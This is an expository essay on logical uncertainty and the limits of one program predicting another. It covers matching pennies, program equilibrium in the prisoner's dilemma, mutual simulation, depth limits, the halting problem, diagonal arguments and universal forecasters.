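# Logical uncertainty and the limits of simulating another program to predict its output

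## Programs, source code and uncertainty about computations

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that logic already settles. The usual example is the output of a computer program, which someone can be unsure of despite having the complete code, because they have not run it. Most of the time they can simply run it. Prediction is harder when the predictor is itself a program and the program it has to predict is also predicting it. Computability theory, which studies what programs can and cannot compute, shows that there are limits to what either program can compute about the other. This is a problem for game theory and decision theory, since both start from an idealised reasoner who can deduce every consequence of what it knows.

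The game of matching pennies shows the difficulty. Two players each pick heads or tails without seeing the other's pick. The first player wins a dollar if the picks match, and the second player wins a dollar if they differ. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, suppose that both players are computer programs with unlimited computing power, and that each has the other's source code and knows the exact state of the world when play begins. Each cell of the table lists the first player's winnings, then the second player's.

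| | Second plays heads | Second plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| First plays heads | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| First plays tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

(Many textbooks have the loser pay the winner, with −1 in place of 0. The reasoning is the same either way.)

Suppose that both programs predict correctly and play to win. If the first is going to play heads, the second will play tails. But the first can predict this, so it will play tails instead. The second will then play heads, and the first will switch back to heads. In every cell of the table, one player loses and would have won with the other pick, which it would have made if it had predicted correctly. Yet each program's code determines whether it outputs heads or tails, so at least one program must fail to predict the other. More computing power cannot help, because both already have unlimited computing power.

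### Programs, machines and oracles

*On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) gives an exact form to the idea that code fixes an output. It describes an imaginary device that works on a paper tape divided into squares, each blank or bearing one symbol. At any moment the device is in one of a finite number of internal states and scans one square. Its program is a finite table that lists, for each combination of state and scanned symbol, what to write, which way to move along the tape, and which state to enter next. *Turing Machines* (De Mol, 2018) gives an example with two states. In the first state, the machine writes 0, moves one square to the right and enters the second state. In the second, it writes 1, moves right and returns to the first. Starting from a blank tape, it produces 010101 and so on without end.

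Such a machine is deterministic. Its state and the symbol it is reading determine its next move, so the same starting tape always leads to the same result. Turing contrasted these "automatic" machines with "choice machines", which stop at certain points until an outside operator chooses how they continue. A third kind, the probabilistic program, can flip coins, so its code determines only the probabilities of its outputs.

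A program halts when it reaches a state in which it stops, and its output is whatever it has produced by then. De Mol's machine for adding 3 and 4 starts with the two numbers as blocks of 1s separated by a gap, closes the gap, erases the surplus 1s and halts. The machine that writes 010101 never halts. No program can correctly determine in advance, for every program, whether it will halt. This result about the halting problem goes back to Turing's paper, although he asked there whether a machine keeps printing digits forever.

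Turing also showed how one program can take another as its input. He rewrote the tables as strings of letters and the letters as digits, so that every machine has a number. His own machine for 010101, which has four states because it leaves every second square blank, becomes a 47-digit number beginning 31332. He then designed a single universal machine that computes whatever any other machine would compute, given that machine's description on its tape. De Mol explains that one region of the tape contains the description and another contains a running record of the described machine's steps so far. The universal machine looks up the rule that fits the latest entry in the record, writes the next entry, and repeats. Here, simulating a program means finding its output by running its code step by step in this way.

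Turing machines have as much tape and time as they need. De Mol notes that some computable functions would take more memory than anyone could build out of all the atoms in the universe. This idealisation makes negative results very strong, because if no Turing machine can do something, a faster computer can't do it either.

Some arguments need a device that can do more than any program. Turing imagined one in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938), "a kind of oracle" that answers questions of one fixed kind. He declined to describe it further except to say that it could not be a machine. A program with an oracle follows a table like any other program, except in one special state, where it puts a question to the oracle, gets the answer in a single step, and enters one of two further states depending on the answer. A halting oracle, for example, answers whether a given ordinary program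 halts.

Fallenstein and colleagues point out that, in a game, a program with a halting oracle can predict an ordinary program but cannot in general predict another program that also has the oracle. Turing had already proved a similar result about machines with his oracle. No such machine can determine, for every machine with the same oracle, whether it goes on printing digits forever.

### How two programs can contain each other's code

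Players can easily get each other's source code by exchanging it before play. The game theorist Ken Binmore, quoted by Fallenstein and colleagues, imagines them doing this with their code numbers. It is less obvious that two programs could have each other's code built in from the beginning. If each contained the other's whole text plus some instructions of its own, each would have to be longer than the other.

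Quining gets round this. It is a technique by which a program can refer to its own source code, and it takes its name from the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. EECS 70's *Self-Reference and Uncomputability*, a set of lecture notes from Berkeley, introduces it through instructions in English. An order to print a certain sentence yields only the sentence, without the order. An order to print the sentence twice comes closer but loses the quotation marks. What works is an instruction such as this:

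> Write the next phrase, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write the next phrase, then write it again in quotation marks:"

Anyone who carries out the instruction produces an exact copy of it. The same words appear twice, once as an order to follow and once as text to copy, so no part of the instruction has to contain the whole.

By Kleene's second recursion theorem, for any program P(x, y) with two inputs there is a program Q with one input such that Q(x) = P(x, Q). Q behaves exactly as P would if given Q's own code as the second input. A programmer can therefore write "let y be my own source code" in a program, and the theorem guarantees that this instruction can be implemented.

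For two programs, the trick needs two templates, a and b, each a piece of program text with two gaps. Let fill(t, u, v) be the text t with u in its first gap and v in its second, each in quotation marks.

```
template a:   left = [gap 1];  right = [gap 2];
              opponent = fill(right, left, right);  ...

template b:   left = [gap 1];  right = [gap 2];
              opponent = fill(left, left, right);   ...

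program A = fill(a, a, b)
program B = fill(b, a, b)
```

When A runs, "left" is template a and "right" is template b, so A computes fill(b, a, b), which is the full text of B. When B runs, it computes fill(a, a, b), which is the full text of A. Each program contains both templates, not the other program's full text, and rebuilds its opponent's code from them. The dots stand for whatever the programs then do with that code, and the trouble in matching pennies begins there.

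### Uncertainty about a known computation

Once A has rebuilt B's code, it has every fact that bears on B's move, but it still has to work out the move. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) distinguish two kinds of uncertainty that could arise in a case like this. They imagine a computer with an input wire and an output wire, running an algorithm that the observer knows. The observer may be unsure of the output because the input came from a coin toss they did not see. This is empirical uncertainty, which can be removed only by looking at the coin. Or the observer may know the input but not have worked out what the algorithm does with it, for example if the program computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is odd or even. This is logical uncertainty, which thinking alone can remove.

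The 87,653rd digit of pi is known. According to Live Science's *Pi has been calculated to trillions of digits*, the technology outlet StorageReview computed 314 trillion digits in 2025, using one server that ran for 110 days. A short program that halts defines the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit, so that digit is as definite as the first one, but no known method comes close to reaching it. A person who has no shortcut would presumably give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 10%. Garrabrant and colleagues remark that they would distrust the methods of a reasoner who was almost sure, for no reason, that the digit was a 9.

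Other definitions differ slightly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines logical uncertainty as uncertainty about the consequences of one's beliefs, whereas *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015) applies the term to sentences whose truth values nobody has calculated. For programs the two definitions are nearly equivalent, because someone who knows a program's code and input has beliefs that imply the output but has not yet calculated it. The output of a halting program is a theorem, and Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) point out in *Inductive Coherence* that a step-by-step record of the run amounts to a proof of it. They also give a more everyday example than pi, in which a reasoner wants to know which of two algorithms will be faster on a particular set of data without spending the time to run both.

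Most real situations mix empirical and logical uncertainty. A player in matching pennies who does not know which of two programs it faces must first find out which one it is, an empirical question, and then work out what that program will play, a logical one. A distant digit of pi and the opponent's move are hard to predict for different reasons. Unlimited computing power would settle the digit, because nothing in the computation of pi depends on who is predicting it. Both programs in the game have unlimited computing power by assumption, but this does not settle the opponent's move, which depends on what the opponent computes about the player.

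### Mixed strategies and equilibrium

Classical game theory deals with matching pennies by allowing the players to randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, for instance heads with probability 0.7 and tails with probability 0.3. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others, meaning that no player could expect to gain by changing strategy alone. A player in equilibrium therefore gives positive probability only to actions that do at least as well as any other.

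In matching pennies, this determines both players' strategies. Let q be the probability that the second player plays heads. The first player expects q dollars from heads and 1 − q from tails. If q were above ½, the first player would always play heads. The second player's best response would then be to always play tails, so q would be 0, a contradiction. If q were below ½, the same argument with heads and tails swapped would make q equal to 1, also a contradiction. So q is ½, and by the same reasoning the first player also plays heads with probability ½. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, and each player wins half the time.

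Fallenstein and colleagues object that this solution requires an explicit list of players and gives them a power to randomise, although a player in the real world is an ordinary physical object. A deterministic program cannot play a mixed strategy. A program with a coin could have "heads half the time" written into it, but it is harder to say how a program that works out its best action from the code around it would arrive at those odds. Against an opponent who plays half and half, heads and tails have the same expected payoff, so the calculation does not favour any particular mixture.

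Randomness plays no part in the other standard game, the prisoner's dilemma. The police question two prisoners separately, and each can cooperate with the other by staying silent or defect by informing. With higher numbers standing for better outcomes, a typical set of payoffs is:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

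Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does (3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0). The only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect, which leaves both worse off than if both had cooperated. If the other player's move is fixed, predicting it is useless, because a player should defect against any prediction. But a program that reads its opponent's code can make its move depend on what it finds there. For example, it might cooperate only with opponents that will cooperate with it. To do so, it has to determine what they will output, and they may have to determine its output first.

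Fallenstein and colleagues name two obstacles to determining a program's output. The first is that simulation fails in a prediction cycle, a chain of programs in which each needs the output of the next and the last needs the output of the first. The second is a version of the liar's paradox. If some procedure could determine the output of any program, somebody could write a liar program, which uses that procedure to determine its own output and then outputs the opposite.

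## Why programs that simulate each other never finish

Suppose programs A and B are playing matching pennies, and each has rebuilt the other's code. Each can try to find the other's move by running that code. A wins if the moves match, so it runs B and plays the same move. B wins if the moves differ, so it runs A and plays the opposite move.

```
program A                    program B
line 1   x = run(B)          line 1   y = run(A)
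line 2   output x            line 2   output the opposite of y
```

Line 1 of A simulates B, and A cannot reach line 2 until that simulation ends and gives x a value. But the simulated B runs its own line 1, which simulates A, and this inner A starts another simulation of B. In the trace below, each line is a simulation inside the one above it.

```
A, line 1: starts B, waits for x
    B, line 1: starts A, waits for y
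        A, line 1: starts B, waits for x
            B, line 1: starts A, waits for y
                ... and so on
```

If two programs must each simulate the other to the end before producing an output, neither ever finishes. Suppose some runs did finish, and pick one that took the fewest steps. It had to simulate the other program to the end, and that simulated program must have finished in fewer steps than the run containing it. This contradicts the choice of the shortest run. The argument holds however fast the computer is.

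If a universal Turing machine runs A, its tape holds a record of A's steps. Those steps consist of simulating B, so the record comes to contain a record of B's steps, which comes to contain another record of A's steps, and so on. The tape keeps filling up, and a real computer would run out of memory. The machine never returns to the same state with the same tape, so an observer can't notice a repetition, as they could with a simple loop.

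No run reaches line 2, so its contents don't matter. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) describes the same regress. In the prisoner's dilemma, a natural strategy for a program is to simulate its opponent, with its own code as the opponent's input, and see whether the opponent cooperates. If both programs do this, neither finishes.

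### Chains of predictions that end

Simulation works when the chain of predictions ends. Suppose program C runs D, D runs E, and E outputs heads without running another program. Then E finishes, so D finishes, so C finishes.

Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) prove a general version of this in *Program equilibrium*. In their model, each player's program is a decision tree, and each branch has a condition on what the players do. They draw an arrow from one decision to another whenever the second depends on the first. If the arrows never form a cycle, exactly one outcome satisfies every condition. The proof also gives a method for finding that outcome, which first settles the decisions that depend on no others, then repeatedly settles those that depend only on decisions already settled, until none are left.

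The proof relies on the number of decisions being finite. If program 1 runs program 2, which runs program 3, and so on through all the whole numbers, the chain never finishes, even though it never returns to its start. A program can also fail to finish without being part of a cycle. Any program that runs A will run forever because A does, even if neither A nor B ever runs that program.

Two programs can respond to each other and still finish if each move depends only on earlier rounds. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Two such players cooperate in every round. If one of them defects in the first round instead, they take turns defecting until the game ends. In both cases, every chain of dependence ends at the first round. The programs may never finish if each player's move depends on what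 the other does in the same round.

Simulation can work in a single-round game if one player chooses a program first, as the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out in an interview, Filan's *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). The first player submits a program that runs the opponent's program and copies its move. The second player sees this program before choosing and does best by submitting one that always cooperates, which earns 2 points, while one that always defects earns 1. If both players choose at the same time, each may submit the copying program, and then neither program finishes.

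A program can also read its opponent's code without running it. One well-known program for the prisoner's dilemma compares the opponent's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise. The comparison always finishes because both texts are finite, so two copies of this program cooperate. But an extra space in one of the texts makes both programs defect.

### Binmore's argument

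In a passage from *Modeling Rational Players* (1987) that LaVictoire and colleagues quote, Binmore argues from the problem of mutual prediction that a rational player has to consider opponents who reason differently from itself, because it should be able to exploit those who play badly. Otherwise it might resemble a bridge expert who usually loses, but insists that the play was correct and would have won if the opponents had played correctly too.

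To exploit bad play, a player must predict it. Fallenstein and colleagues quote Binmore as saying that even a universal Turing machine with the opponent's code cannot "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game". Binmore concludes that perfect rationality is, in this sense, an unattainable ideal.

Taken literally, the claim is too strong. A can play matching pennies against a program that always plays heads and predict it perfectly. More generally, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024) that if the game and the opponents' strategies are computable, one program can simulate all of them together from a player's point of view. Taking part in the game does not prevent prediction as long as the opponents' programs do not have to run the player's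 program in turn.

If A and B simulate each other, a third machine outside the game that runs A to predict the result will never finish either, because A never makes a move. The obstacle is therefore the cycle of simulation, and taking part in the game matters only because it allows a cycle to form. Binmore's conclusion still holds after this correction, because a perfectly rational machine would have to predict every opponent, including one that is equally rational and is trying to predict it.

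The cycle also arises when someone reasons with pencil and paper, instead of running code, about what the other side expects. As Wyeth and colleagues describe it, a player who maximises expected utility needs beliefs about the opponents' strategies, and those strategies presumably depend on the opponents' reasoning about the player.

### Rings with two answers and rings with none

A simulation that never finishes gives no answer, but a consistent answer may still exist. One way to look for it is to assign each program a possible output, without running any of them, and check whether each output follows from the others under that program's rule. An assignment that passes this check is a fixed point.

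Suppose several programs that output yes or no form a ring. Each one predicts the next, the last predicts the first, and each either copies its prediction or reverses it. In one such ring, P1 copies P2, P2 reverses P3, and P3 reverses P1. If P1 outputs yes, then P3 outputs no, P2 outputs yes, and P1 outputs yes, as assumed. The outputs are also consistent if P1 outputs no, with every output swapped. But if P1 reverses P2 instead, neither output is consistent. If P1 outputs yes, then P3 outputs no and P2 outputs yes, so P1 must output no. If P1 outputs no, the same steps force it to output yes.

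Whether a ring has a consistent assignment depends on whether the number of reversals is even or odd, not on the number of programs. Going once around the ring flips the starting value once for each reversal. An even number of reversals brings the value back unchanged, so both starting values work and the ring has exactly two consistent assignments, while an odd number brings it back flipped and leaves none. The smallest ring with an odd number of reversals is the liar program, a single program that reverses its prediction of itself, and every method of prediction fails on it, including simulation.

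The same pattern appears in paradoxes about truth. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-Reference and the Acyclicity of Rational Choice*, notes that a liar paradox can arise from several sentences that refer to one another in a loop, even if no sentence refers directly to itself. For example, one side of a card might read "The sentence on the other side is true" and the other side "The sentence on the other side is false". This loop has one reversal, and there is no consistent way to label the sentences true or false. If both sides read "The sentence on the other side is true", the sentences can both be true or both be false.

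In the prisoner's dilemma, two programs that each cooperate if and only if the other does form a ring with no reversals. They can consistently both cooperate or both defect. Matching pennies has one reversal, since A copies and B reverses, so it has no consistent pair of moves. Simulation finds no answer in either game. The trace looks the same in both, because the copying and reversing happen at line 2. But while a better method might lead the two cooperators to one of their consistent outcomes, no method can find a definite pair of moves that satisfies both rules in matching pennies. (Probabilities can help there, since a program that outputs yes half the time also outputs no half the time.)

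*Embedded Agency* gives an example that doesn't involve computers. Someone is trying to draw an accurate map of a road that is still under construction, but the builders read the map and build the road to differ from it. If the builders followed the map instead, a map of any route they could build would be accurate.

Their other example is rock-paper-scissors, where two players who are trying to win and can predict each other better than chance also run into a liar paradox. With three moves, we have to check each starting move instead of counting reversals. Suppose the first player is going to play rock. An opponent who predicts this plays paper, and the first player, predicting paper, plays scissors, which contradicts the assumption. Starting from paper or scissors leads to the same kind of contradiction. But three players in a ring can all succeed if each only has to beat the next, because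 rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock.

Van der Hoek and colleagues call an outcome coherent if every action in it satisfies the condition in that player's program. They find the same results for the two games between copiers and reversers, but richer conditions allow other numbers of coherent outcomes. Suppose five people vote. Three of them vote yes if and only if a majority does, and the other two vote yes if and only if everyone does. Three outcomes are coherent: everyone votes yes, everyone votes no, or only the first three vote yes. In the last case, the first three form a majority, and the other two vote no because the vote is not unanimous.

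Checking whether a given outcome is coherent is easy, but van der Hoek and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of programs has any coherent outcome is NP-complete. An efficient method for deciding this would also give an efficient method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and nobody knows of one.

LaVictoire and colleagues object that looking for fixed points is not an algorithm, because many interesting cases have several fixed points or none. Van der Hoek and colleagues had anticipated a similar objection, and compared coherent outcomes with Nash equilibria, which are useful even though a game can have more than one. That is a fair defence of coherence as a description of reasonable outcomes, but it does not help a program that has to output something, since the definition gives it no way to choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

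### Limiting the depth

The obvious fix is to give A and B a depth limit, so that they stop simulating after a certain number of levels and use a default move. A program with limit 0 plays heads without simulating anything. A program with a higher limit simulates its opponent with a limit one lower and responds to the result as before. Every run now finishes, because the limit drops by one at each level until it reaches 0.

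The limit has to be part of the input for this to work. Otherwise, the simulated A would be the same deterministic program as the outer A, running on the same input, so either both would start another simulation or neither would.

In matching pennies, the moves at the first five limits are:

| Depth limit of both programs | A plays | B plays | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | heads | heads | A |
| 1 | heads | tails | B |
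| 2 | tails | tails | A |
| 3 | tails | heads | B |
| 4 | heads | heads | A |

At limit 2, A simulates B at limit 1 and gets tails, so it plays tails. B simulates A at limit 1 and gets heads, so it plays tails. Each row depends only on the row above it, and the moves at limit 4 are the same as at limit 0, so the pattern repeats every four rows.

So deeper simulation does not bring the programs closer to a right answer. With a limit of 1,000,000, they both play heads and A wins. With a limit of 1,000,001, B switches to tails and wins. Changing both programs' default to tails swaps heads and tails throughout the table but doesn't change who wins. If only B's default changes to tails, the table starts from its current second row, and the winner at each limit is reversed.

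When both players have the same limit above 0, the loser has predicted the winner's move wrongly. At limit 2, for example, B correctly predicts that A would play heads at limit 1, but A also has limit 2 and plays tails. B would win every time if its limit were exactly one higher than A's, because it would simulate A at A's real limit and play the opposite. Likewise, A would always win if its limit were exactly one higher than B's. The two limits can't each be one higher than the other, so whichever player loses could have won by choosing a different limit. Choosing a limit is therefore another game of matching pennies, played with numbers instead of heads and tails.

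Looking too far ahead can be as bad as not looking far enough. If A's limit is three higher than B's, A always loses. It copies the move B would make if B's limit were two higher, which in this game is always the opposite of B's real move. For example, A at limit 3 plays tails, while B at limit 0 plays heads.

Depth limits work better when two programs in the prisoner's dilemma copy each other. Both programs play the default move, whether that is to cooperate or defect, at every limit, so the simulations have no effect on the outcome. Depth limits work less well when each program plays the opposite of the other's move. With heads as the default, both programs play heads at even limits and tails at odd ones, although it would have been consistent for one to play heads and the other tails.

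In a ring of copiers and reversers that all have the same limit, the outputs are consistent only if the defaults were consistent. Copying and reversing lose no information, so each row of such a table determines the row above it as well as the one below. If two neighbouring rows are the same, every earlier row must be the same too, including the defaults. A depth limit is still a sensible precaution for a chain that ends. With a limit of 3 or more, C correctly predicts D, because E outputs its own move before the simulation reaches the default.

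Passing the limit along also lets an opponent exploit the program. Suppose that A is a copier with a limit of 10 in the prisoner's dilemma. An opponent could submit a program that cooperates whenever its limit is below 10 and defects when its limit is 10. A simulates this program at limit 9, where it cooperates, so A cooperates too. The simulation is accurate for limit 9, but the opponent plays at limit 10 and defects, earning 3 points while A earns nothing. A program that stops at a random point, like one that Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) discuss in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, does not need to pass a limit along.

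Another option is to limit the number of steps. Suppose that A and B each simulate the other for up to a million steps and use a default move if they have no answer by then. When A simulates B, the simulated B spends its whole million steps simulating A and needs at least one more to output its move. A stops the simulation before then. The same happens to B, so both programs use their defaults without having predicted the other's move.

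Real tournaments between programs have time limits too. Filan took part in one where players submitted short JavaScript programs for the prisoner's dilemma, and the organisers disqualified any program that ran for too long. Many entrants avoided simulation and had their programs search the opponent's code for a piece of text that signalled cooperation. Oesterheld recalled an earlier tournament in which programs also searched for particular words. As far as he remembered, the winning program contained those words but defected.

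## Why no procedure can predict the output of every program

A program can try to predict another program's output without running it, for instance by searching for a proof of what the output will be. This sometimes works where simulation would run forever, but no method works for every program. To prove this, we take any proposed method and use it to write a program whose output the method fails to predict.

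A universal predictor is a procedure that returns the correct output for every program that halts. It must also return an answer for every program that never halts, though any answer will do. Simulation meets the first requirement but fails the second, because simulating a program that never halts also takes forever. Someone who has waited a long time for an answer may have no way of knowing whether one is coming.

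### The liar program

Suppose that a program P is a universal predictor. By quining, a programmer can then write the following program, which contains all of P's code:

```
program D
line 1   d = my own source code
line 2   x = P(d)
line 3   if x is 1, output 0; otherwise, output 1
```

P always gives an answer, so D gets past line 2 and halts, which means P has to predict D's output correctly. But if P's answer is 1, D outputs 0, and if P's answer is 0, D outputs 1. Any other answer is also wrong, because D outputs only 0 or 1. This contradicts the assumption that P is a universal predictor, so no program is a universal predictor.

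D is a liar program of the kind that Fallenstein and colleagues describe. The proof is a diagonal argument, which uses a procedure to build a case on which that procedure fails. It holds no matter how P works or how long P takes.

The liar sentence, "This sentence is false", has the same structure. If it is true, then it is false, and if it is false, then it is true. But the sentence clearly exists, so escaping the contradiction means revising something as basic as what truth is or which sentences have a meaning. The contradiction about D is easier to escape, by giving up the assumption that P exists. Without P, line 2 has nothing to run, so D doesn't exist either. The argument about D is therefore an ordinary proof that P does not exist.

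The liar sentence can also be made into a theorem. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) states the version that the logician Alfred Tarski proved for arithmetic. If every sentence of arithmetic is given a code number, no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the numbers of the true sentences. If one did, a technique much like quining would produce a sentence that is true exactly when the formula does not pick out that sentence's number, which is a contradiction. The paper uses this to show that no formula can define a probability assignment that gives every truth of arithmetic probability 1.

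Tarski's theorem rules out even a definition of arithmetical truth. Program outputs can be defined, because a formula can express that some record of steps starts with a given program and ends with a given output. The theorem about D rules out only a program that computes these outputs and always gives an answer.

### What D does when P is a real program

If P is a program intended as a universal predictor, then D is also a program, and its behavior is definite. Either P predicts D's output incorrectly, or P never answers and D never halts.

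| What P does with a program | P's answer about D | What D does |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers 1 | 1 | Outputs 0 |
| Runs it for a million steps, then answers 1 if it has not finished | 1 | Outputs 0 |
| Runs it until it finishes | None | Never halts |
| Answers "don't know" if the program contains P's code | "Don't know" | Outputs 1 |

In the second row, P runs out of steps before the simulated D gets past line 2, as happens when two programs with the same step limit simulate each other. So P answers 1, and the real D then outputs 0. In the third row, D simulates itself, forming a prediction cycle with only one program.

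An observer can easily predict D. In the first, second and fourth rows, the observer can run P on D's code and reverse the answer. P's programmer could use that result to add an exception to P, so that it gives the right answer about D. This would work because D still contains the old version of P. But the improved P has its own liar program, which contains the improved version, and adding an exception for that program leads to another liar program.

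In *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, Valmari (2013) argues that any program that tests whether other programs halt fails on infinitely many cases, even if it is allowed to answer "I don't know". Adding an exception with the right answer can fix any single failure, so no case defeats every tester. But the corrected tester will always fail on some other case.

### Turing and the halting problem

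Textbooks usually give the diagonal argument for halting rather than for outputs. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) presents the common version. Suppose that a program could decide, for any program and any input, whether the program halts on that input. We could then use it to write a program q that takes the code of a program p and checks whether p halts when given its own code. If p halts, q goes into an endless loop; otherwise, q halts. When given its own code, q would therefore halt if and only if it did not halt. This is a contradiction, so no program can decide halting. The argument doesn't need quining, because q receives its own code as input.

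A program that decided halting would make universal prediction possible, since a predictor could check whether a program halts, run it if so, and output 0 if not. The reverse is also true if outputs can be any whole number. To find out whether a program halts, we could write a second program that runs the first and outputs the number of steps it took. We would then use the universal predictor to get the second program's output, and run the first program for that many steps. If the first program has not finished by then, it never will, because the predictor would have given the correct number of steps for any program that halts.

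Turing's 1936 paper contains neither the halting problem nor the argument about q, and the word "halt" does not appear in it. Hamkins and Nenu quote ten authors who credit the halting result to the paper, and add a passage from one of Hamkins's own books. Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a number, and he called a machine circle-free if it prints infinitely many binary digits. A machine can fail to be circle-free without getting stuck in a repeating loop. Hamkins and Nenu give the example of a machine that prints a digit whenever it finds another pair of primes that differ by 2. If there were only finitely many such pairs, it would search ever larger numbers forever without printing another digit.

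Turing's main result of this kind is that no program can decide which machines are circle-free. Suppose that one could. It could then go through all machines in order, keep the circle-free ones, and list the digits that each one prints. The start of the list might look like this:

| | 1st digit | 2nd digit | 3rd digit | 4th digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | **0** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Machine 2 | 1 | **1** | 1 | 1 |
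| Machine 3 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 |
| Machine 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| New sequence | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new sequence reverses each digit on the diagonal, so it differs from machine 1 in the first digit, from machine 2 in the second, and so on. A program can follow these steps to compute it, so some circle-free machine on the list must print it. This is a contradiction, because the new sequence differs from every sequence on the list. Diagonal arguments get their name from tables like this one.

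From this, Turing derived that no program can decide whether a given machine will ever print the symbol 0. This is almost the halting problem, because a programmer can change any program so that it prints a special symbol just before it halts and at no other time. Asking whether the program halts is then the same as asking whether it prints that symbol. According to Hamkins and Nenu, Stephen Kleene gave the familiar self-referential argument in a 1952 book, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu conclude that Turing "essentially proved" the halting result, which seems fair because the remaining step is so short.

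Henry Gordon Rice later extended the result to other questions about what programs compute. If some programs compute a function with a certain property and others don't, no program can decide for every program whether its function has that property. Valmari's example is whether a given program correctly checks the syntax of C++ code.

### Why a halting oracle does not help

A program with a halting oracle can predict every ordinary program, even a liar program like D, because it can check whether the program halts before running it. But no program with a halting oracle can predict every program with a halting oracle. If such a program Q existed, somebody could write a program E that runs Q on E and outputs the opposite of what Q predicts. E uses the oracle because it contains Q, so Q should predict E correctly, but its prediction is wrong, as it was with D. A more powerful oracle, which determines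 whether programs with the first oracle halt, would make it possible to predict E. However, the same argument shows that no program with the more powerful oracle can predict every program with that oracle, and it applies to every further oracle of this kind.

Some writers go further and argue that a machine able to solve the halting problem would be self-contradictory. Ord and Kieu, in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation*, reply that a contradiction arises only if a type of machine can carry out the diagonal construction for machines of its own type. They compare this with the primitive recursive functions, which are computed by programs whose loops each have a number of repetitions fixed before the loop starts. These restricted programs always halt, so an ordinary program can predict all of them by running them. No restricted program can predict all of them, because another restricted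 program could run that predictor on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicted. This limit on restricted programs does not make ordinary programs impossible.

Ord and Kieu also discuss an imaginary machine that takes half a second for its first step, a quarter of a second for its second, and so on, so it completes infinitely many steps in one second. It has one special square, which it can mark but never erase. To find out whether an ordinary program halts, the machine simulates the program and marks the square if the program finishes. After one second, an operator looks at the square.

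This machine can also simulate others of its own type, but it cannot use the simulation to do the opposite of what it predicts. To do that, it would have to mark its square exactly when the simulated machine never marks its own. It would need infinitely many steps to establish that the simulated machine never does, and would then have no steps left to mark its own square. An ordinary program that uses the machine as an oracle can reverse the answer, but the combined system can no longer solve the halting problem for systems like itself.

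### Forecasting a sequence

The diagonal argument also applies to a forecaster that never sees any code. Suppose a program F reads the bits of a sequence one at a time and predicts each bit before seeing it. If F always answers, another program can generate a sequence by running F at each step and writing down the opposite of its prediction. F is wrong about every bit of this sequence.

For example, suppose F predicts whichever bit has been more common so far, and predicts 0 if there is a tie. It starts by predicting 0, so the first bit is 1. It then predicts 1, so the second bit is 0. The bits are now tied, so the pattern repeats, and the sequence is 101010 and so on. A forecaster that looks for alternation can easily predict this sequence, but it fails on some other one.

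The problem remains if F gives a probability for each bit, because the sequence can always continue with a bit to which F gave a probability of at most ½. As Legg points out in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), F then does no better than random guessing, even though the sequence follows a fixed rule.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which aimed to define how strongly any evidence supports any hypothesis. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) explains that Putnam took the goal to be a machine that could learn any pattern. Putnam required the method to be computable and to eventually detect every pattern that a program can generate. The diagonal sequence shows that no method of Carnap's kind can meet both requirements,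 which Putnam described as an argument against a "cleverest possible" learning machine.

Putnam thought that scientists had a method that escapes the argument. They use the first proposed hypothesis that fits all the data so far, and if somebody ever proposes the true one, they eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg objects that this is only a general scheme. A definite method must specify which hypotheses are proposed and when, and any computable specification will leave out some computable pattern. This objection seems right, since a forecaster that follows such a specification is just another F.

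*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes a forecaster that learns every computable sequence, but no program can compute its predictions. It averages the predictions of all computable forecasters, giving more weight to those that have done well so far. One obstacle to computing this average is that no program can list exactly the forecasters it needs, those that always answer. Nor can a program list all the computable functions that give an answer for every whole number. If it could list them as f<sub>1</sub>, f<sub>2</sub> and so on, then g(n) = f<sub>n</sub>(n) + 1 would also be such a function, but it would differ from every function on the list.

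### How complex a good forecaster must be

A forecaster learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. A forecaster can't learn every computable sequence, but it might learn all the simple ones. Legg measures a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates it.

For any length n, some forecaster learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It has built into it the number of programs of length n or less that output bits forever. At each step, it runs all programs of these lengths in parallel until that many have produced enough bits. It then predicts using one whose output matches the sequence so far. With enough data, only programs that generate the right sequence still match. The forecaster is only slightly longer than n, since it consists of fixed code and a number that takes roughly n bits to write.

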